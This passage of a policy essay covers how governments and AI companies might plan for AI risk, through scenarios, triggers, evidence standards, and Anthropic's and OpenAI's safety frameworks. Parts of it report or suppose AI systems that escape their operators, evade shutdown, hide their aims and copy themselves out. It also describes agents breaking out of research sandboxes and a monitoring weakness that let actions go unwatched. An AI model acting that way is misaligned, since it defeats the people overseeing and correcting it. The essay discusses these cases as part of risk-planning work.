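- A public agency or approved auditors would test models, and the authorities could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
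- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027 and is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Even a 90-day wait would slow progress by less than 90 days per model, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait would mainly give people time to study a new model before it helps design the next one, which is useful only if they can find its faults in that time.

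People who want a halt think Amodei's proposal falls far short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and that safety experts say the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. thezvi replies that if even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, the race is not worth the faster development it encourages.

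This criticism is about whether developers can learn to control much more capable AI within a few years, which is what divides pacing from halting. Pacing gives them time to learn, but if they can't, it only postpones the disaster. Amodei accepts this logic, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say in that passage what evidence would convince him. Supporters of a halt need to explain whether a ban would bind the countries and companies most likely to break it. In the invented table, their case depends on the halt's catastrophic loss staying much closer to 100 than to 700.

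Pacing aims mainly to lower the probability of catastrophe, and resilience aims mainly to lower the loss if harm occurs. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000, cutting the probability to 4 per cent reduces the expected loss by 10, and so does cutting the damage by a fifth. Doing both reduces the expected loss by 18. Resilience also helps in the much more likely future of serious but survivable harm. It does not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, so the more a minister worries about extinction in particular, the more she should favour pacing or a halt.

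The two camps have also moved closer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people taking part. Narayanan thinks people will stay in control as long as the process needs them at enough points, but could lose control if the loop is fully closed. He considers closing the loop a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power. Amodei's waiting period targets the same process. They disagree about how close it is and how much it would change, but a government could require companies to keep people in the loop without deciding who is right.

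## Testing plans against several possible futures

Most of the work on a real plan is filling in a table like the minister's. Her officials have to imagine how the plan would operate in many different futures, find those in which it fails, and change it before any of them happens.

### How robust decision making works

Governments usually decide which future is most likely, or rank dangers by likelihood and impact, and then look for a plan that suits the result. Officials who use robust decision making instead start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. They want a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

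The method grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics about RAND's computer war games challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers refused, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. RAND researchers later decided that this had been the wrong challenge. A simulation that cannot predict a battle may still help a navy choose ships useful in most of the battles it might have to fight.

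Suppose a government plans a national AI incident response unit to contain serious failures of AI systems and attacks that use them. All the figures in this example are invented. Officials first frame the decision by writing down their goal, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, and how these are connected. Their goal is to deal with every serious incident in the month it happens. The draft plan provides three teams, or 90 team-days a month.

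They are unsure how many incidents there will be and what kind of model will be involved. A developer runs a hosted model on its own computers and can switch it off, so a team needs only 10 days for each incident. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so a team needs 30 days to track down the copies. The officials then run the plan through twelve futures and work out how many team-days each would require:

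| Serious incidents a month | All hosted | Half of each | All open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 8 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 16 | 160 | 320 | 480 |

Three teams are enough in six of the twelve futures. The next step is to find out what the other six have in common. Here, failure depends on whether the models are hosted or open-weight, as well as on the number of incidents. The unit can manage eight incidents a month if all the models are hosted, but it fails with four if they are all open-weight.

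The officials therefore consider two revisions. Doubling the number of teams from three to six would make the unit adequate in nine of the twelve futures. Keeping three teams but arranging in advance for cloud companies and internet providers to find and cut off copies would also make it adequate in nine, if this reduced the work on an open-weight incident to 10 days. With both changes, the unit would be adequate in all twelve. The officials should then test it against harder futures, since even the improved unit would fail at 20 incidents a month.

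An official who predicted four incidents a month, all with hosted models, would expect to need 40 team-days and might hire only two teams to save money. Two teams would be enough in the future she predicted but would fail in eight of the twelve futures. Six teams, however, would be idle almost nine-tenths of the time in the quietest future. Planning for the predicted future is cheaper if the forecast is reliable, so robustness is worth paying for only when the forecast may be badly wrong.

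In a full study, analysts run a computer model thousands of times and use statistical software to find the conditions under which a plan succeeds or fails. Water agencies have tested their supply plans this way. Nobody has a tested model of how AI will affect a whole society, so governments that test AI plans mostly rely on a few written scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future and is not meant as a prediction.

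### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 so that British departments could test their policies against the same futures. The scenarios are based on six critical uncertainties (important factors that are hard to predict): how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and the public can access the best models, how secure AI is against misuse and loss of control, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate.

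The five scenarios follow three trajectories. Progress slows in the first two, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks by 2030. It continues at its present rate in the next two, and AI matches most people at most such tasks. In the last it accelerates sharply, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
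|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so progress doesn't stop in any of the five futures. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn gets 3 for access in its own description and 2 in an annex.

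The office built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible or incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition the office kept most of this structure but rewrote the evidence and all the stories. It also separated job displacement from adoption, because people may use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

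Some of the scenarios changed a lot. Open Frontier's predecessor had a capability score of 3 in 2023, and lowering it to 1 produced a future in which AI does serious damage even though progress has slowed. Two older scenarios about dangerous advanced AI were merged into Take-Off. The office also added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with opportunities. In that scenario, AI mostly helps workers, and countries agree on safety standards.

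The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also assumes that the British government does nothing new about AI, because a scenario that included a successful response would hide weaknesses in the plan being tested. A real government would probably react to some of these events, so the scenarios are somewhat bleaker than a forecast would be.

Five scenarios are a tiny sample of the 15,625 combinations possible on six five-point scales, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several. The intrusion into Hugging Face a month later already mixed such elements. In the Open Frontier scenario, rogue agents coordinate in vast numbers and open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the leading closed developers.

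### An incident response unit in five futures

The scenarios can expose weaknesses in the response unit that staffing calculations would miss. Suppose the draft plan also requires developers and operators of critical services to report serious incidents, and lets the unit order a company to suspend a model. The plan then depends on four assumptions: somebody notices the incident, the company can switch the model off, the country can manage without it, and foreign companies and governments cooperate.

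All four hold fairly well in Slow Burn. AI agents sometimes delete documents or fall under an attacker's control, but defences keep pace with most attacks, so the unit has little to do. After a fall in AI share prices in 2028 slows the economy, a finance ministry looking for savings might close it. The unit would then be missing if a breakthrough came later, and the Government Office for Science warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for one. Officials could reduce this danger by placing the unit inside an existing cyber-security agency, where its staff would have other work.

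In the Open Frontier scenario, the power to suspend a model is ineffective because criminals and hostile states run open-weight systems, and no company can recall the copies. These systems can conduct cyberattacks lasting weeks. Some agents escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown. Many of the most popular models are Chinese, and Western rules have little influence on their makers. The unit would need the arrangements with cloud companies that helped in the staffing example, and it would have to spend more of its time restoring victims' computers.

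The unit does best in Augmented Growth, where earlier accidents have persuaded developers to take safety seriously. But many people can no longer do their jobs properly without AI. Suspending a model that hospitals rely on might harm more patients than the original fault. The plan therefore needs a way to restrict a model in stages, and essential services need to practise working without it.

This dependence is more dangerous in the Transformation Economy scenario, because two American companies supply nearly the whole market and AI runs parts of the payment system. A British order to suspend one company's model could stop a large part of the economy. The company might also refuse the order, and Britain would have little leverage because access to the best systems partly depends on a country's political alignment. The unit would need an agreement with both companies and the American government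 before any crisis, and essential services would need a second supplier.

In Take-Off the unit fails at the first step because nobody recognises the incident. The leading AI system has acquired aims of its own and hides them. Its misbehaviour looks like a series of unrelated faults, and each repair appears to work, so the unit would close its cases and report success. The unit might also use the same system to analyse those cases. Britain gets only limited access to the newest models, several months after the American government. Officials could have one team look for patterns across closed cases using tools that don't depend on the leading model, but this might well fail against a system that outperforms experts at nearly everything. Other policies would have to stop such a system from gaining control of critical services.

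When officials run the revised unit through the scenarios again, they will find that some improvements conflict. An automatic shutdown at the first sign of trouble would add a little protection in Take-Off, but in Augmented Growth every false alarm would interrupt medical care. Advance agreements with companies and foreign governments are useful in at least four of the five futures and do little harm in any. They should come first unless the officials have strong reasons to expect one particular future.

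### What a government must be able to do

*AI Scenarios 2030* leaves each department to work out what it would need in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this systematically in August 2026 with capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security. Planners who use it ask what a government must be able to do across many crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, they would ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would have to shut the model down.

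The team varied the scenarios in each of its four classes of threat along three axes with two values each, giving eight combinations per class. For loss of control, the axes were whether the AI was in a few hands or many, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team picked the most severe.

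They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, the raters first answered three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the crisis create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

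They also scored, on three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would do. Keeping the scores separate prevents a high score on one from hiding a failure on another. For example, a power to disconnect data centres might be very effective and very damaging, but averaging the two scores would make it look moderate.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might choose capabilities that help without doing severe harm, only those that would change the outcome of a crisis, or only those that have no substitute in the worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues found that two coordination capabilities, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a fuller study confirms this, a government could start building these two capabilities before its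 advisers agree on how likely disaster is or how cautious to be.

The rule that counts only decisive capabilities was the exception. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of the scenarios, while containing systems already in use was decisive in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely ended a crisis.

The team recommends naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking beforehand which laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in the response. Both measures cost very little. The team cites a Chatham House report that found governments had built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, when it would have been better to have them in place already.

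Mengesha and colleagues warn against relying on the particular rankings. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating themselves. A full study would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, and anyone who rated all 1,820 pairings would have to give more than 9,000 answers. Many of the ratings are informed guesses, because no state has ever tried to contain a rogue AI system. The team also assumed a generally competent government, which not every country has.

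One of their rating conventions may also favour coordination. When they rated a capability, they assumed that the capabilities that take over from it were already in place. They therefore rated mobilising a government's institutions as if somebody could then contain the AI. Yet they judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. A government that prepared only coordination might gather the right people quickly but leave them unable to act. The team recognise this danger, writing that a state with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

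### How the choice of scenarios decides the result

In the 2000s, American planners used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. When planners count how many scenarios call for each capability, a set like this gives terrorism four-fifths of the weight, even if nobody believes it makes up four-fifths of the danger. The same scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

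The staffing example has the same weakness. Extra teams and agreements with cloud companies each made the unit adequate in nine of the twelve futures. If the officials had left out the futures with only open-weight models, the extra teams would have been enough in seven futures and the agreements in six. If they had left out the futures with 16 incidents a month, the agreements would have been enough in nine and the extra teams in eight. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing which futures to include, without changing any calculations.

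The choice of scenarios can also bias the result unintentionally. The British health department adapted *AI Scenarios 2030* for hospitals and social care, but used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios because it assumed AI would be highly capable. That was reasonable for a study of how the health service might change, but the department left out Open Frontier, in which criminals with cheap open-weight models generally outpace defenders. A hospital's IT staff would want to prepare for that scenario.

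Mengesha and colleagues fixed their axes before writing any scenarios. Doing so makes this kind of bias easier to see but doesn't remove it, since somebody still chooses the axes. Seven of their 28 scenarios are existential, so an unweighted count gives existential disasters a quarter of the influence on the result. Officials can check how much such choices matter by leaving out each group of scenarios in turn and recalculating. They can also invite someone who dislikes the plan to add a few scenarios.

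People also tend to think vivid stories are more probable than they are. Take-Off includes a leaked memo suggesting that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. This detail is useful to the response unit, whose staff can discuss who would receive such a memo and whether they would believe it. But like any added detail, it makes the whole story less probable. After a day rehearsing Take-Off, officials may find it more familiar and more likely, so anyone who wants them to estimate its probability should ask before the exercise.

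A government also has to set priorities, even if its scenarios don't come with likelihoods. If the response unit can afford only one improvement, its officials might have to choose between more teams and agreements with cloud companies. The two options give different results in only two of the twelve futures. Of those two, more teams would succeed only in the one where all the models are hosted and there are 16 incidents a month, and the agreements would succeed only in the one where all the models are open-weight and there are eight. If the options cost the same and either failure would be equally bad, the officials need to judge only which of those two futures is more likely. That is much easier than estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it is still a judgment about probability, and officials who refuse to make it will end up choosing out of habit or following whoever argues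 loudest.

### Joining stories to loss estimates

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add probabilities to scenarios without relying on the people who write the scenarios to supply them. They are concerned that risk estimates omit many possible AI disasters because nobody has imagined them. They also describe what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, as British planners did with coronaviruses.

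Their model comes from American terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. In the scenario, the bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carried the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the scenario was specific enough for them to identify the buildings and policies it would affect.

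For AI, one group would write an equally detailed story of a disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate the disaster's probability over a given period and the loss it would cause. The organisers would add the result to their estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publish the story with the figures, and commission another.

The basic calculation adds up the expected yearly losses from all the events. Suppose underwriters think an AI-assisted attack that stops card payments has a 1-in-50 chance each year and would cost £10 billion, which is an expected loss of £200 million a year. They think an AI failure that shuts down the electricity grid has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would cost £500 billion, which adds £500 million. Their total is £700 million a year, whereas an analyst who counts only past disasters would put it at zero. These figures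 are invented, and the sum is valid only if no loss is counted under both events.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk. But the proof measures the analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate and assumes that the analyst can't produce a better one, so it largely assumes its conclusion. If underwriters give every frightening story too high a probability, each new story adds to the overestimate of total risk. The paper acknowledges this possibility and shows that an analyst who ignored the stories might then avoid a false alarm.

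The best part of the proposal is that it separates writers from underwriters. An underwriter who has not spent weeks inventing a disaster finds it easier to call it nearly impossible. However, her scepticism does not guarantee accuracy, because underwriters have records of ordinary cyberattacks but none of people losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing reference classes therefore applies to underwriters too. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI. The first stories should probably concern payment systems and power grids, where later events could show whether the underwriters judged the risks well.

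It is also unclear how much of this work should be public. Criminals could learn from a detailed story, and Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might choose harms that people had not imagined and prepared for. They suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for institutions to learn from one another. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to share their scenarios with allies, arguing that the scenarios come from published sources and that an adversary could work out the gaps in a state's defences anyway.

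Leaders can also use loss estimates to work out what a particular measure is worth. If the response unit cut the payments attack's damage from £10 billion to £6 billion, it would save an expected £80 million a year. A unit that cost £30 million a year would be worth having even if the attack were half as likely as the underwriters thought, and even if they were completely wrong about the electricity grid.

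## Acting in stages, with signposts and triggers agreed in advance

Officials who test a plan against several futures usually find that some cheap measures are worth taking now, while some expensive ones would be a waste unless AI becomes much more dangerous. They can take the cheap measures now, write down which developments would justify the expensive ones, and prepare enough that those would be ready in time. Planners call such a sequence an adaptive pathway.

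An adaptive pathway needs signposts and triggers. Signposts are developments that officials monitor to see which future is approaching. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which somebody takes an action agreed in advance. Two advisers can agree on what to do if AI reaches a dangerous level, even if one expects that to happen by 2028 and the other expects it never to happen.

### How London plans for a rising sea

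The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is a good example because it has already been through a full revision. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan with its partners in 2012, and it benefits about 1.42 million people. The planners did not know how far the sea would rise this century. Building for the worst projection might mean spending billions on defences nobody needed, but London might flood if they built for a middling one.

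The London Climate Change Partnership (2021) describes how the planners rejected options that were ineffective, very expensive or too harmful to wildlife or shipping. Four pathways were left, each a sequence of actions with points at which somebody has to decide what comes next. The work starts with maintaining and raising the existing defences, and the choice between pathways comes later. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* gives the current timetable:

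| Period | Main actions |
|---|---|
| Until 2035 | Maintain the defences and plan their upgrades |
| 2035 to 2050 | Upgrade the defences, and choose the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 |
| 2050 to 2100 | Have the chosen option in place by 2070, and upgrade the defences again |

Every five years the Environment Agency checks the signposts in its plan for the Thames estuary, including the number of people and homes there, the condition of the flood defences and the latest projections of sea-level rise. It revises the plan every ten years. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), explains that the plan also has rules for switching from one pathway to another as the projections change.

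The agency reached the 2040 date by working back from 2070, when the new or improved barrier has to be operating, and allowing 30 years for planning, approval and construction. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the method, applies this reasoning to each key indicator and allows for uncertainty when setting the decision point.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the present barrier is adequate until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and that replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise another 30 centimetres during the work, so the city must start by the time the rise reaches 60 centimetres, or 45 if the sea rises by 1.5 centimetres a year. If the city waited until the rise reached 90 centimetres, it would spend the next 30 years without an adequate barrier.

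The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full revision, in 2023, moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The planners had originally favoured two options for the barrier, but they kept all the options open after finding that the costs and benefits were much closer than before. They also increased the time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An institution can therefore misjudge how long its own response will take as well as how fast the threat will grow, and underestimating either can set a trigger too late.

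This approach is harder to apply to AI than to the estuary. The results of AI tests may depend on who pays for them, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas neither problem arises when a gauge measures the tide. A review every five years would also be too infrequent for models that companies replace every few months. In both cases, though, public bodies need others to act, because governments own hardly any of the most capable AI systems and the Environment Agency owns just 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences. The agency therefore depends on many landowners and organisations, as Julia Brown, who chairs the plan's advisory group, said in an agency press release.

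### A trigger table for AI

The same backward calculation works for AI, except that capabilities tend to grow by doubling. Suppose a ministry wants new protections in place before AI agents can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 80 hours, and the protections take a year to install. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every six months, the ministry must start when they can manage 20-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the ministry must start when they can manage 10-hour tasks. When officials don't know which rate applies, they should use the lower figure unless starting early is very expensive.

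The table below shows what a government might agree in advance. It uses the incident response unit from the earlier staffing example, and all the thresholds and times are invented.

| Signpost | Who measures it | Threshold | Action | Responsible body | Time needed | Condition for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack outside systems without instructions | Incident response unit, from compulsory reports | Two serious cases in three months, or one that reaches an essential service | Essential services cut agents' access to their control systems | Sector regulators | 2 weeks | Six months without a serious case, confirmed by audit |
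| A model breaks into well-defended networks unaided | National AI institute, with unpublished tests | 30 successes in 100 attempts | Emergency repairs at essential services; full access for vetted defenders only | Cyber-security agency | 3 months | The repaired networks withstand the same model |
| An open-weight model approaches that level | National AI institute | 10 successes in 100 attempts | Hire recovery teams and activate agreements with cloud companies | Incident response unit | 6 months | Yearly review of staffing, since nobody can recall the copies |
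| AI speeds up the development of AI | Independent evaluators inside the companies | Twice the earlier rate of progress for six months | A waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor | AI regulator | 1 day, if the law already exists | Lapses after a year unless the legislature renews it |

The threshold for open-weight models is lower because the response takes longer and a published model can't be withdrawn. The waiting period in the last row takes only a day to impose if the legislature has already created the power. If it hasn't, imposing the waiting period will take as long as passing a bill, perhaps a year or more, and the trigger should be much lower.

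The number of attempts matters too. If the institute made only 10 attempts and acted on 3 successes, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would set off the trigger by luck about a third of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, this would happen about 1 per cent of the time. Testing more also helps avoid arguments later, because a company has good reason to dispute a threshold that depends on one or two lucky attempts.

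### How much evidence to require

Disagreements about a threshold are often disagreements about the standard of proof. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard.

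Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both statements and reply that governments can make evidence harder to get by demanding too much of it before they act. They argue that the evidence governments have now is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure, and a good safety record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

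Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress, in a debate about tobacco, to take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The comparison with AI is limited, because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence for the most severe claims about AI is thin. The tobacco case shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that those who make the demand about AI are doing so. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 authors had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument may still be right.

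Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

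They list 15 such measures, including a public register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the European Union had nine of the 15 in full and five in part, while the United Kingdom had one, a national AI institute. The laws would change what companies write down as well as what they publish. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers, because an engineer's written warning can later sway a jury. A company that has to record dangers and show the records to outsiders has less to gain from not knowing about them.

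Bommasani's side of the debate has since recommended several of the same measures, including testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers, so the two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. They have not settled how much proof a costly restriction needs, and no single standard would suit every measure. If a measure would prevent a possible loss of £1.5 billion, a government that minimises expected loss should pay £400 million for it when the probability of the loss exceeds about 27 per cent (400 ÷ 1,500). If the measure cost only £15 million, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

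Casper and colleagues may understate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible, which is reasonable if registering only means filing a form. The same claim would be less reasonable for a full outside audit of a small company, or for thousands of incident reports that a regulator has no staff to read.

### What a year of reporting is worth

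Whether evidence justifies its cost depends on what the government would do with it. Suppose operators of essential services could install controls that limit what AI agents can do on their networks. The controls cost £400 million and would prevent a loss of £1.5 billion if the threat is serious. If it isn't, there is no loss to prevent. An adviser puts the chance of a serious threat at 20 per cent, so the expected loss from doing nothing is £300 million. That is less than the controls cost, so she would not install them.

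The government could instead spend £20 million on a year of compulsory incident reports and audits. The adviser thinks these would have an 80 per cent chance of producing alarming results if the threat is serious and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of a serious threat, given the result | Best response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 24% | 67% | Install the controls | £400 million |
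| Reassuring | 76% | 5% | Do nothing | £79 million |

Weighting the two losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of £156 million, £144 million less than without the reports. That difference is the value of the information, about seven times what the reports cost.

The information has value only because it can change the decision. If the controls cost £1.2 billion, the government would not install them even after alarming results, since the expected loss would be only £1 billion. The reports would then be worth nothing for this decision, although they might help with others.

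A more worried adviser, who puts the chance of a serious threat at 50 per cent, would install the controls immediately if she had to choose today. But by the same arithmetic the reports are worth £70 million to her, so she too should wait for them if no damage would happen in the meantime. If damage could happen, the two advisers may disagree. Waiting is the better plan for the first adviser unless a serious threat would do more than £775 million of damage before the controls were ready, and for the worried adviser unless it would do more than £125 million. They could narrow the disagreement by installing the controls at the most exposed operators during the year of reporting.

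### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that makes an if-then commitment sets a trigger for itself. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such commitments are attractive because they settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when. Anthropic published an influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the policy is meant to address risks that don't exist when it is written but could emerge rapidly.

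According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its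 commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

The defence is right about the wording, but a promise that lapses under competitive pressure gives little protection, because that pressure was the main reason to want a binding promise. Still, critics go too far when they call every commitment worthless, because companies have made real sacrifices to keep some of them.

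Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on other tools, with sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In the terms Casper and colleagues use, Anthropic replaced a substantive promise with process promises. Outsiders may learn more about the company's risks than before, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May. The Thames plan also changes, but at intervals fixed in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a threshold because it has become inconvenient.

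A company's promise to slow down only if its rivals do can still mean something. If all the leading developers made the same promise and could verify one another's conduct, a single agreed trigger could slow them all at once. Without verification, each can wait for the others indefinitely. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to harmonise, check and enforce the companies' commitments, which no company can do for its rivals.

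### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the decisions to people inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's commitment was tested in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for cyber-security. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

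A good trigger should make people act before they are sure, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and kept a significant number of tasks paused until they met those rules. Partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

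OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to its most powerful cyber tools and strengthened its protections against harmful use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these protections could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cyber-security.

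When a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release but don't prohibit release, so releasing Astra did not in itself break the commitment. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when the model had reached it, and had the final decision on whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, outside testers can inform that decision but can't veto it.

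OpenAI said on 18 August that it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It wants the new version to combine safeguards for training and deployment, which may well make it stricter. But people who rewrite a rule while a model is at the threshold know which product the new rule will affect, so outsiders should compare the two versions line by line.

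The best trigger OpenAI adopted that summer is a narrow rule that settles in advance what staff should do when they aren't sure whether a security alarm is real. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the staff responsible. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

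In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before deciding to restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

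The public learned about the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

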